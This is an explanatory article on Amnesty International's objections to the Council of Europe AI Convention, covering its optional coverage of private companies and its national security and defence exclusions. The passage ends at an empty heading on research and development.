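# Amnesty International's criticism of exemptions in the Council of Europe AI treaty

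## The treaty negotiations and Amnesty's statements

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (the Convention) is the world's first legally binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states based in Strasbourg, adopted it on 17 May 2024. The human rights movement Amnesty International had published its objections to the draft on 11 April. Amnesty supported a treaty but objected that this one would let states exclude private companies, and that it exempted national security, national defence, and research and development.

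### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its members are all 27 EU states and 19 others, such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Turkey and Armenia. The EU can pass laws that bind its members, such as the AI Act of 2024, but the Council of Europe cannot legislate and works mainly through treaties, which each state is free to join or ignore. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court in Strasbourg that hears complaints under it. Its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, gives an opinion on a draft treaty, and its Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers, then decides on the text and adopts it.

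The AI Act and the Convention also differ in purpose. The AI Act sets rules for putting AI systems on the EU market and using them there. The Convention focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not expressly regulate the economic side of AI, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the official commentary on the text.

A framework convention sets general principles and duties and lets each state choose the laws by which it will meet them. Later agreements can add detail. The UN climate convention of 1992 worked this way, and the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement followed under it. The AI treaty is also a framework convention. The preamble of the draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December 2023 referred to the treaty's "framework character", which further instruments may supplement. Some of the vagueness that Amnesty disliked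 is therefore normal for this type of treaty, but the exemptions are not inherent to it, because a framework convention can describe states' duties in general terms and still cover every actor and every field.

By signing a treaty such as this, a government shows that it intends to join, and under the general law of treaties it must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The treaty binds the state only after the state has ratified it, usually with its parliament's approval, and the treaty has come into force. A state that has signed is called a signatory, and one that has also ratified is called a Party. The Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that five states, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, must consent to be bound before the Convention can enter into force. Canada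 counted 13 signatories on 11 February 2025, the day it and Japan signed. Other states signed later, including Armenia, whose foreign minister signed on 27 January 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Armenia's *Signing of the Convention on the Protection of Human Rights* (2026).

Ratification can come long after signature. The EU signed in September 2024, but its executive, the European Commission, did not propose that the EU "conclude" the Convention, the EU's equivalent of ratifying it, until 3 June 2025 (EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025) reproduces the proposal's reasoning). Many signatures are therefore weak evidence that any signatory has taken on obligations.

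### Who negotiated, and when

Work began in 2019, when an Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence started to examine whether a binding treaty was feasible. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over in 2022 and drafted the text. At a 2023 summit in Reykjavík, the member countries' heads of state and government committed to finishing it as a priority, according to the Council of Europe's overview of its AI work.

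The 46 Council of Europe members and the EU negotiated the treaty with 11 states from outside the organisation. Seven of these were in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay and Argentina), and the other four were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The European Commission represented the EU, and its delegation included people from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The Council of Europe wanted a treaty that countries on other continents could join. This gave governments with quite different legal systems a say in its scope, and they disagreed most visibly about companies.

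Civil society had a smaller role. The Council of Europe counts 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry, together with several international organisations, as actively involved. But observer organisations could attend only the plenary sessions, and only potential future signatories could join the drafting group. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit observer that studies automated decision-making, pointed this out early in the talks in *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention*. Hoxtell (2025), in the Global Public Policy Institute research report *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, concluded that the restricted participation weakened the treaty's democratic legitimacy, although states commonly draft treaties among themselves. The restriction also meant that groups excluded from the drafting had to base their arguments on the drafts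 the committee chose to publish.

One such draft appeared on 18 December 2023. It contained the results of the second reading, with every provision still subject to reservations, and was to serve as the basis for the third and final reading. Negotiators met in Strasbourg in January 2024 and again from 11 March, and had a finished text by 15 March. This March 2024 draft then went to the Parliamentary Assembly. On 26 March Zoltan Taubner, secretary to the Committee of Ministers, sent the Assembly a provisional version of the explanatory report. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2024) printed the covering letters with the draft.

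The Assembly unanimously approved the draft on 18 April but regretted that it treated public bodies and companies differently, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May at its annual ministerial meeting. The treaty opened for signature on 5 September at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. DW's *US, UK, EU sign international AI treaty* (2024) reported that the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed that day, and that the Council of Europe's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, urged the signatories to ratify it.

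Amnesty's submission of 11 April came four weeks after the negotiators had finished and one week before the Assembly's vote. By then only the Committee of Ministers could still change the text, and any real change was unlikely because it meant reopening a compromise that 57 states and the EU had just struck. But Amnesty had raised the matter before.

### Amnesty's first objection, November 2023

In early November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 governments signed a declaration on the risks of AI. David Nolan and Hajira Maryam, of the Algorithmic Accountability Lab at Amnesty Tech, Amnesty's technology programme, responded the same week with an opinion article, mostly about the summit, on PoliticsHome, a British political news site. In *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, they objected that talk of catastrophic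 future risks had drawn attention away from harm that AI was already doing, for example in welfare systems and through facial recognition, and that no human rights groups had attended. They liked much of that week's American executive order on AI, but argued that such pledges could not replace binding regulation, because only enforceable law lets the people worst affected hold anyone to account.

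Nolan and Maryam presented the Council of Europe's draft treaty as a route to binding rules, but wrote that some states, "including the UK and US", were trying to weaken it by excluding the private sector and adding loopholes for national security. Two of Amnesty's later objections were therefore in print about four months before the negotiators finished. The article gave no evidence for the claim about the two governments and did not discuss any clause of the draft. Its force came from the contrast between the governments' recent public signing of a voluntary declaration and their alleged resistance to binding commitments in Strasbourg.

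### The open letter and the word "hollowed-out"

The best-known appeal against the exemptions came from organisations other than Amnesty. DARE network's *Open letter to Council of Europe’s AI Convention negotiators* lists the initiators as AlgorithmWatch, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) and the Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the association of public broadcasters, joined on 25 January 2024, according to EBU's *Civil society coalition calls for a comprehensive AI Convention* (2024). More than 30 organisations backed the letter when it was first published, according to Müller and Vieth-Ditlmann in the AlgorithmWatch press release *Europe’s Approach to AI regulation*. AlgorithmWatch's *The Council of Europe’s Convention on AI*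 (2024) puts the number at over 90 for the version of 5 March, a few days before the last round of talks.

The signatories demanded that the Convention cover the public and private sectors equally and that the negotiators reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. Such exemptions remove a whole field of activity from the rules, regardless of the individual case. In support of the first demand, the signatories wrote that "a hollowed-out Convention will provide little meaningful protection" to people subject to powerful AI systems. The phrase is probably somewhat older than the March version, since it also appears in an undated copy with fewer signatories in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve outs*.

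Canadian campaigners used nearly the same sentence in *Canada must safeguard human rights from AI risks*, a CAIDP appeal to their own government. Its references include a June 2023 article from the news site Euractiv, with a headline about the United States pushing to water down the treaty. That lends some support to what Nolan and Maryam had written about the US government, but not about the UK government.

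The phrase is not Amnesty's. Amnesty is not among the signatories in AlgorithmWatch's copy of the *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), or in the longer list in ECNL's copy (2024), which adds groups such as European Digital Rights and Statewatch. AlgorithmWatch's copy still invited new signatures, so Amnesty could have signed later. Amnesty did not use the phrase in its own submission five weeks later. That submission made both of the letter's demands in different terms and also addressed the exemption for research and development, which the letter had not.

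### The submission of 11 April 2024

Amnesty International addressed its *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* (2024) to the two bodies that had yet to deal with the draft. On the accompanying web page, it asked the Assembly to consider the points at its spring session of 15–19 April and the Committee of Ministers to do so after that. It also asked for a revised text that included the missing safeguards.

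Amnesty opened its statement by welcoming the Council of Europe's decision to draft a first binding human rights instrument on AI. It reasoned that a first treaty would set a standard for regulation elsewhere, so the treaty's gaps would matter beyond the states that joined. Amnesty did not ask the ministers to abandon the Convention or governments to refuse to sign, which separates its position from the view that a weak treaty is worse than none. It also did not say what states should do if the ministers adopted the draft unchanged.

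Amnesty grouped its recommendations under nine headings, only two of which concern who and what the Convention covers. Under one, it rejected the blanket exemptions for national security, defence, and research and development. Under the other, it asked that the Convention apply directly to companies and other non-state bodies, and to public authorities at every level of government, including the constituent states of federations. Under the remaining seven, it called for outright bans on certain uses of AI, duties framed as rights instead of principles, public registers of AI systems, human rights checks by developers and users, remedies, the involvement of affected communities, and firmer wording throughout. Its objection to the exemptions was part of a wider complaint that the draft required too little of states, even where it applied.

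Annex I lists what Amnesty considers the minimum for any AI regulation, whether local, national or global. Much of it repeats the main text in general form, but it adds points on generative AI and online platforms' recommender systems. Its passage on loopholes rejects exemptions for policing, national security and the military, and any discretion for companies to opt out of the rules. The passage does not list a research exemption, although the annex asks for registration and transparency while systems are tested in real conditions. The objection to the research clause therefore looks more like a response to this draft than a standing demand.

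Annex II lists the research behind the submission in 15 entries, 13 of them Amnesty's own publications and campaigns and two joint civil society texts on the EU's AI Act. Several reports deal with police and welfare authorities: the London police's database of supposed gang members, predictive policing in the Netherlands, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and automated welfare decisions in Serbia. These reports are good evidence for binding rules on AI but are less relevant to the exemptions, since the Convention already covers ordinary policing and welfare.

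Other entries relate more closely to the disputed clauses. Two reports on TikTok and one on European exports of surveillance technology concern companies. A 2023 report on facial recognition used against Palestinians in the occupied territories concerns security, and Israel was one of the negotiating states. Amnesty based its claim that European governments abuse security powers chiefly on *Dangerously disproportionate*, a January 2017 report on counter-terrorism measures. That report predates most of the AI systems at issue. For its legal arguments, Amnesty relied largely on outside authorities, including UN human rights experts and the Court of Justice of the EU.

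The submission is Amnesty's main statement on the Convention. In its annual report covering the year the treaty was adopted, *The State of the World's Human Rights* (2025), Amnesty used the global chapter on technology to criticise governments for retreating from their commitments to regulate AI. The AI law it named there was the EU's AI Act, which it said limited some of the worst uses but "failed to put people and their rights at its centre".

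## The choice left to states on private companies

Article 3(1) requires a state that joins the Convention to apply it in full to its own public authorities. For private companies, the state may either apply the main chapters or take measures of its own design. Amnesty called this choice a major shortcoming of the draft, and governments argued over it into the last round of talks.

### How Article 3(1) works

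The treaty covers activities in the "lifecycle" of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The lifecycle runs from a system's design to its retirement, so it includes the activities of developers as well as users.

Point (a) requires each Party to apply the Convention to what public authorities do with AI and to what private actors do on their behalf. The Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) defines a public authority as any public-law body, down to municipalities, and any private person who exercises official powers. The report also includes contractors, private providers of public services and public procurement under point (a). The Convention therefore still applies when a welfare office buys its software from a company.

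The boundary between points (a) and (b) will sometimes be open to dispute, since phrases such as "acting on behalf" depend on what counts as public power, which is unclear. The Lund University legal scholar Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, matches point (a) to the general rules on when a state is responsible for private conduct, for example because it has delegated public powers to a firm or directs what the firm does. Point (a) probably covers a recruitment agency when it screens jobseekers under a contract with a public employment service, but the same agency falls under point (b) when it screens applicants for a bank.

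Point (b) covers all other private actors. Each Party "shall address risks and impacts" from these actors' AI activities in a way that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose, and must declare to the Council of Europe's Secretary General how it will do so. It can either apply Chapters II to VI to private actors or take "other appropriate measures", which the article does not define. Chapters II to VI contain most of the Convention's substance, including general duties to protect human rights and democratic processes, principles such as transparency, equality and privacy, and provisions on remedies and risk management. Whichever option it chooses, a Party may not use point (b) to limit its existing international human rights obligations.

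A state makes its declaration when it signs or ratifies, and can amend it at any time. The Council of Europe text does not require that an amendment increase protection, and sets no notice period for one. A Party must wait at least three months to leave the Convention, but only has to submit a new declaration to replace Chapters II to VI with other measures.

### How the clause arose

The first drafts did not give states this choice. Stoyanova shows from the published texts that the drafts of June 2022 and early 2023 covered AI activities by both public and private actors. They also included the categories "AI provider" and "AI user", which could have allowed the treaty to regulate companies directly. The committee dropped both the broader scope and these categories in its July 2023 draft. A month earlier, Euractiv had reported an American-led push to exclude private companies, in an article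 that a forum user reposted as *From EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*.

By December 2023 the negotiators were considering three versions of the clause, which the Council of Europe published together. Option A covered all AI activities, whether public or private. Option B applied the Convention to public authorities and asked states to take "appropriate steps" on private entities. Option C covered everyone in principle, but states would address the risks from private entities only "progressively". The final clause follows the structure of Option B and takes the phrase "risks and impacts" from Option C, but omits the word "progressively". None of the three options would have let a state ignore companies completely.

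According to the National Law Review, the United States wanted an "opt-in", under which the treaty would cover a country's companies only if its government so chose. The European Commission initially wanted the treaty to cover the public and private sectors by default. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* reported in January 2024 that the Commission would oppose the American plan out of concern for human rights in the private sector. As a concession, the Commission offered an "opt-out" from certain obligations. If a government did nothing, the treaty would cover its companies under the opt-out but not under the opt-in.

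Several governments sided with the United States. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, a law firm's summary, names Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom, and says they and the United States had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* names Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom as American allies in the final round in March. These accounts support Nolan and Maryam's earlier claim about the British government, but they are second-hand, and Akin Gump wrongly describes the United Kingdom, a Council of Europe member, as an observer. Official records add little because the drafting group met in confidence. When Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat about the preparatory documents in 2025, it replied that states'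 positions were not public.

The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) and two other American trade groups urged Secretary of State Antony Blinken not to support binding requirements for the private sector, according to SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*. They feared that giving regulatory authority to an unelected European body could undermine American leadership in AI. The civil society groups behind the open letter disagreed, warning in the copy of the letter on ARTICLE 19's site that leaving companies out would give them a "blank check".

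The United States had a strong bargaining position because it is home to the leading AI companies, and European governments wanted its signature. But if getting that signature meant leaving those companies out, the treaty gained much less from it. Critics quoted in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* argued that a treaty without the private sector would lose credibility.

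The final Convention adopted neither side's preferred default. Every Party must make a declaration, and the Convention has no rule for a Party that fails to make one. Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* cited early reports that the compromise would let states "pick and choose" whether to apply the treaty's provisions to the private sector.

### Amnesty's objection

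Amnesty International objected to this discretion. It argued that private actors are involved throughout the AI lifecycle and lead most of the world's AI development, so letting states treat them separately puts the treaty's aim at risk. It added that the drafters knew of the danger, since their draft explanatory report described harms that private use of AI can cause, such as disinformation and prejudiced decisions about individuals. Amnesty said the Convention "must directly apply to private actors" and demanded that the ministers correct the clause before adopting the text.

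Treaties rarely impose duties directly on companies, as Amnesty's wording would require if taken literally. The Convention binds states, and even Chapters II to VI consist of instructions to governments, most of which begin "Each Party shall". A company would have duties only under the national law that a government used to carry out those instructions. Amnesty probably meant that every Party should have to apply the chapters to companies. Option A, which was still under negotiation four months earlier, would have had roughly that effect.

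Amnesty gave no figures for its claim about who develops AI, but the claim is hard to dispute. The Explanatory Report's list of AI uses that can affect human rights includes credit checks, staff recruitment and targeted advertising, which are largely private business. Amnesty was less convincing when it likened the clause to the discretion that the EU's AI Act gives industry, because Article 3(1)(b) gives the choice to governments. A company cannot opt out by itself, although it can lobby its government to choose the looser route.

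The ministers left the clause as it was. Its wording in the March text, printed as the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), differs from the adopted Article 3(1) only in editorial details, such as "the Framework Convention" where the final version has "this Convention". The one related change is in Article 36, which lists what the Secretary General must pass on to other states. The adopted list expressly includes declarations on private actors, though a catch-all entry in the draft would already have covered them.

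### Whether the clause is an exemption

The Council of Europe does not regard this choice as an exemption. When it announced the Convention's adoption, it described the two routes as two ways of complying. The Convention's text supports this view well. Point (b) is a duty, and it refers to the Convention's object and purpose, which is to make AI activities "fully consistent" with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Convention also forbids reservations, apart from one for federal states, so a government cannot use a reservation to exclude its companies when it joins.

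The Explanatory Report partly supports the defence. It says that a state does not fulfil point (b) by merely acknowledging the risks, and must adopt or maintain legislative, administrative or other measures. But it adds that a state does not necessarily need new legislation and may rely on "administrative and voluntary measures". A government could therefore claim to comply by endorsing an industry code of conduct. It is unclear whether a weak code would be enough, and the report cannot settle this because it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

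Stoyanova's analysis also partly supports the defence. The second route seems to leave states wider discretion, but Stoyanova ultimately finds the two routes hard to tell apart. On this reading, point (b) places "positive obligations" on states, which are duties to protect people from harm by others, including by preventing it. The European Convention on Human Rights already works this way, binding only states but requiring them to regulate private conduct in some situations. Yet Stoyanova also counts the decision to regulate companies only indirectly among the ways the drafters lowered protection.

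Another reason the two routes differ little is that a state applying Chapters II to VI to companies also has a lot of freedom. It can rely on existing laws, and the Explanatory Report accepts non-binding guidance and industry agreements as possible measures under the Convention generally. So Amnesty's preferred solution would not by itself have guaranteed strict rules for companies.

The choice still matters in practice because, under Chapters II to VI, other governments and campaigners can check whether a state's law requires risk assessments, lets people complain and gives them enough information to contest a decision. If a state chooses "other appropriate measures", they can only argue about what is appropriate. The forum for that argument is also weak. Each Party must report on its treatment of private actors within two years of joining and periodically after that, and the Conference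 of the Parties, the meeting of all states bound by the treaty, can discuss the effects of declarations. But the Convention has no court, and Parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The drafters wrote that they expect states on the looser route to develop their approach over time, though this expectation does not bind any state.

The safeguard preserves a state's existing human rights obligations but adds no new ones. It preserves substantial obligations for members of the Council of Europe, because the European Court of Human Rights can hold them to their positive obligations. The court has no jurisdiction over the United States, Canada, Japan or Israel, so the safeguard is weakest for the non-European governments that reportedly resisted coverage of companies.

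"Exemption" is thus too strong a word legally, although Hoxtell uses it when predicting that "exemptions of most private sector activities" will probably limit the treaty's effectiveness. Point (b) lets a state avoid the Convention's specific rules for companies, leaving it with only a general duty that is hard to enforce. Amnesty's worry about this was reasonable, but how much it matters depends on what states choose.

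### What states have chosen

Few states have made this choice so far. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, one ratification and three declarations on private actors for the Council of Europe Convention.

When Norway signed on 5 September 2024, it declared without qualification that it would apply Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. Ukraine declared when it signed on 15 May 2025 that it would take other appropriate measures, but named none.

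The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It declared that it would use the AI Act to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, though other EU law may contribute. This is narrower than Norway's promise because it ties the chapters to one existing law and to activity on the EU market. Amnesty's submission had pointed out that the AI Act does not apply to EU companies when they develop systems for export, and the declaration does not fill that gap.

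The other 18 signatories have made no declaration on companies. They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel, which reportedly opposed covering companies. They are not in breach, since a state may wait until it ratifies. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had called on member states to apply the treaty fully to companies, and Norway is the only individual state that has chosen to do so so far. With so few declarations, it is too early to know whether most states will choose the looser route.

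The Convention also does not yet bind anyone. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The EU counts towards the five but not towards the three. The Convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since both conditions were met. With only one ratification on 23 October, it cannot enter into force before 1 February 2027, and it will take longer unless four more signatories ratified within days of 23 October.

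The three Council of Europe member states will probably have to come from outside the EU. The Council of the European Union approved ratification in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), but concluded that only the EU should become a Party, because the Convention overlaps so heavily with EU law. Under the decision, the Commission should propose allowing EU member states to join alongside the EU only if the EU does not obtain 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, 15 have signed and none has ratified.

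### An example: screening job applicants

Suppose a private company uses an AI system to rank job applicants. The system, trained on past hiring decisions, marks down older people, and the company rejects a qualified 57-year-old without anyone reading the application. The company is not working for a public authority, so point (b) applies. Suppose also that the Convention is in force and binds the government concerned.

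Norway would have to make sure that its law covers the case under each relevant chapter. Article 10 requires measures to ensure that AI activities respect the ban on discrimination. Article 16 requires measures to identify and reduce risks, including, where appropriate, testing before first use. Article 14 requires relevant information to be documented for systems that could significantly affect human rights, and that information must be sufficient for the applicant to contest the decision. The applicant must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. Norway's existing laws may already provide all this. If they do not, Norway has to change them or take other measures. Either way, the applicant would sue or complain under Norwegian law and could not invoke the Convention directly against the company.

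An applicant in the EU would in principle benefit from the same chapters, but as implemented through EU law. The AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and therefore imposes duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight. EU law also bans age discrimination in employment and protects personal data, and the Council listed both sets of rules among the laws relevant to the Convention.

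*Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* reports that the EU has delayed some provisions of the AI Act. According to longform.social's *EU lawmakers fail to agree on watered-down AI Act* (2026), the Council and the European Parliament both backed 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the Act's stand-alone high-risk rules, which cover recruitment. If the Convention came into force before those rules applied, the applicant would have to rely on older discrimination and data protection laws until then.

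Ukraine would have to address the risk of discriminatory hiring software, but the Convention does not specify how. It could apply its labour and data protection law, pass a new act on AI, or promote a voluntary code for employers. The applicant could not count on the specific guarantees of Articles 14 and 16 unless Ukrainian law contained them. Ukraine would still be bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, so it could not leave victims of discrimination without protection. Its approach may also change, because Ukraine is a candidate for EU membership and would have to apply the AI Act as a member.

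## The exclusions for national security, defence and research

A state that joins the Convention must take some action on private companies, even under the looser option. But it may exempt AI used for national security entirely, and the treaty does not cover national defence or most research and development. All three exclusions were already in the Council of Europe's March draft, *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024). Their adopted wording differs by a single "the", so Amnesty's comments apply equally to the final treaty.

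### National security

Under Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities that relate to protecting its national security interests. The exemption applies "with the understanding that" the state carries out these activities in line with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for its democratic institutions and processes. The Convention does not define national security. The clause is permissive, so a government may still apply the Convention to its intelligence services. It does not have to declare its choice, although it must do so for companies.

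Amnesty International called this a blanket exemption and asked instead for case-by-case exceptions that each meet the three-part test. It argued that European states had used growing and largely unchecked counter-terrorism powers against privacy, free expression and freedom of movement, and that the exemption would undermine the treaty's purpose.

Human rights law applies the three-part test to rights that a state may restrict, such as privacy and freedom of assembly. For example, an intelligence service may read a suspect's messages only if a law authorises it, it pursues a legitimate aim such as national security, and reading the messages is necessary and proportionate. The third condition is not met if a less intrusive method would work. Ævarsdóttir (2024), the Icelandic member who examined the text for the Parliamentary Assembly, applied the same reasoning to AI tools that authorities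 use on security grounds in her report, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*.

Courts normally use the test to decide whether a state may restrict a right. Amnesty proposed that states should also have to meet it before setting aside a duty under the Convention. A government must already justify the surveillance. Under the proposal, it would also have to justify separately, for example, not assessing the risks of the software.

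### The judgment and the UN report that Amnesty cited

Amnesty relied on *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (Case C-623/17), a 2020 ruling by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. The case concerned a 1984 British law that let ministers order telecoms companies to hand over communications data in bulk to the intelligence agencies. The data showed who had communicated, where, when and how, but not the content. The agencies processed the data automatically to find threats they did not yet know about. Privacy International, a campaign group, challenged the practice before a British tribunal, which asked the EU court whether EU privacy law applied. The United Kingdom and eight other governments argued that it did not, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state.

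The court disagreed, holding that the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications covers laws that make telecoms companies hand over data, and that a state does not escape EU law merely because a measure serves national security. The directive therefore ruled out general and indiscriminate transfer of data to the agencies. In a companion judgment on French and Belgian cases, the court allowed exceptions. A state facing a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable may order companies to retain everyone's data for a limited time, subject to review by a court or an independent body. The court's press release on both rulings, *Judgments in Case C-623/17, Privacy International* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020), sets out these conditions. Amnesty wanted roughly this model for the Convention, with national security covered by the rules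 and states required to justify exceptions.

But the judgment depended on the directive's wording. The directive excludes "activities of the State" in the field of security, and the Court of Justice of the European Union read this as excluding only what public bodies do themselves, so the directive still covered what companies do on government orders. The court contrasted an older directive that excluded all data processing concerning state security, whoever carried it out. In 2006 it had held that the older directive did not cover airlines' transfers of passenger data to a foreign government. Article 3(2) of the Convention resembles the older text, since the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report says it applies "regardless of the type of entities" involved. The court also accepted that when agencies intercept data without using companies, only national law and the European Convention on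 Human Rights protect the people concerned. The case is a good precedent for keeping security within a legal system's rules, but it gives little reason to think that a court would read Article 3(2) narrowly.

Amnesty also relied on Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism. *Human rights implications of the development, use and transfer of new technologies* (Ní Aoláin, 2023) argued that governments cite an exceptional threat to justify intrusive technology and promise to limit its use, but that the limits rarely hold. It cited a 2017 UN Security Council resolution that required every state to develop systems for collecting biometric data because of concern about foreign fighters from Iraq and Syria. Ní Aoláin found that data collection at borders is now also used to regulate migrants. The report partly blamed such abuse on the lack of an agreed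 definition of terrorism, which lets each state define the term to suit its interests. Article 3(2) has the same weakness, because each government decides in the first instance what its national security interests are.

The warning against a "blank national security exemption" that Amnesty quoted from this report was about the EU's AI Act, which also excludes national security. Ní Aoláin's successor has taken a similar position. *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable*, a Just Security article by staff of Privacy International and the civil liberties group Statewatch, quotes a 2025 position paper in which the Special Rapporteur saw promise in the AI Act's approach as long as states avoid "excessive exceptions" for security, policing and borders.

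### What the proviso adds

The drafters defended Article 3(2) by arguing that other law already covers national security. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the rights and, where the relevant treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The exception applies only "if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security. The Convention therefore still covers ordinary police work, even against threats to public security, unless national security is at stake. It also covers a dual-use system when an authority intends to use it for purposes other than national security.

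This answers the charge that the Convention leaves intelligence services unconstrained, but it does not show that the proviso itself adds much. Article 21 of the Council of Europe treaty preserves all existing human rights obligations, so the same law would bind intelligence services even if Article 3(2) had no proviso. The proviso's only clear addition is the reference to democratic institutions and processes, which the Explanatory Report ties to each state's own legislation.

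Security activities are exempt from the Convention's own procedures and oversight. The duties on risk assessment, documentation and complaints in Articles 14 and 16 do not apply to an intelligence service's AI system. The independent bodies that each Party must set up under Article 26 oversee only compliance with the Convention, so they would have no role here. Ævarsdóttir objected that the mention of international law "does not change the nature of the exemption", and noted that states do not have to report on their use of the exemption, although they must report on private companies.

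The proviso's phrase "with the understanding that" is weak wording for a condition, which makes it harder to argue that a state loses the exemption when its surveillance breaks human rights law. Someone would also have to establish the breach first, and the Convention gives nobody that task.

The drafters also stress that the Convention creates no new human rights. The Conference of INGOs, whose recommendations Ævarsdóttir summarised, argued that if the treaty only adapts existing rights to AI, and those rights already apply to national security, there is no reason to leave that field out. This argument is better than the one a government could make from the same premise, that nobody loses anything under Article 3(2). People rarely learn that an intelligence service has analysed their data, so they depend more on documentation and independent oversight than a rejected job applicant does.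 The Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention is also a precedent, since it covers processing for national security and allows exceptions. On 13 March 2024, during the last round of talks, the organisation's own Commissioner for Human Rights asked that any exemption from the AI treaty have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate.

Amnesty's test would not have been very strict. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, by Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists, criticises all three exclusions but concedes that the European Court of Human Rights has been inconsistent on security and has sometimes given governments wide latitude. Amnesty also left the case-by-case assessment to states. A government would probably have won many disputes, but it would have had to give reasons.

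The European Commission had wanted the treaty to cover companies, but according to Babická and Giacomin, it lobbied for an explicit exclusion of AI developed exclusively for security and defence, to match the AI Act.

### National defence

Article 3(4) reads in full: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It includes no condition about international law. Amnesty International objected, again quoting Ní Aoláin, who had warned that excluding defence would make the treaty irrelevant to the region's most pressing human rights concerns. Her warning goes too far, because the Convention still covers AI in policing, welfare and migration.

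Amnesty wanted more than the removal of the clause. It asked for four rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention:

- a ban on developing, producing, using or trading those that by their nature rule out meaningful human control over the use of force;
- a ban on anti-personnel systems, which use sensors to profile and target people, even if a human has control;
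- regulation of the use of all other autonomous weapons;
- a duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force.

Deleting Article 3(4) would have produced none of these rules. To include them, the negotiators would have had to write a partial arms control treaty into a general one on human rights. Even the Parliamentary Assembly, which opposed the defence exclusion, named the meetings of states under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as the right forum for that work, in a 2023 resolution that Ævarsdóttir recalls. The Assembly supported a ban on lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control, with safeguards for the rest, but the ban Amnesty wants on anti-personnel systems goes further.

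The official justification for Article 3(4) is that national defence lies outside the Council of Europe's powers. The drafters took the wording from Article 1(d) of the Statute of the Council of Europe, the organisation's founding treaty, which sets that limit. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report adds that international law still covers military AI.

The Council of Europe's Statute gives it a reasonable ground for not adopting the weapons rules Amnesty wanted. Babická and Giacomin accept that weaponry, alliances and the conduct of military operations lie outside the organisation's competence, but they point out that the Statute also gives it competence over human rights and that the European Convention on Human Rights applies to defence. Article 15 of that convention lets states suspend some rights in wartime, which would be pointless if the convention did not apply in war. The Council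 of Europe could therefore have required safeguards against human rights abuses through military AI without regulating the weapons themselves. The Statute does not limit the organisation's powers over national security, as Ævarsdóttir noted, so it does not support the exemption in Article 3(2) of the AI treaty.

The two exclusions overlap in practice. When the treaty opened for signature, the Eurasia Group analyst Nick Reiners said that the security exclusion would keep the treaty from affecting Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. The defence exclusion leads to the same result more directly. The Just Security article also cites the American operation in Venezuela in January 2026, in which the military reportedly used AI to map bombing targets. Both governments have described such operations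 as counter-terrorism. A government that calls an operation defence instead avoids even the proviso in Article 3(2), although human rights law and the laws of war bind it either way.

### Research and development

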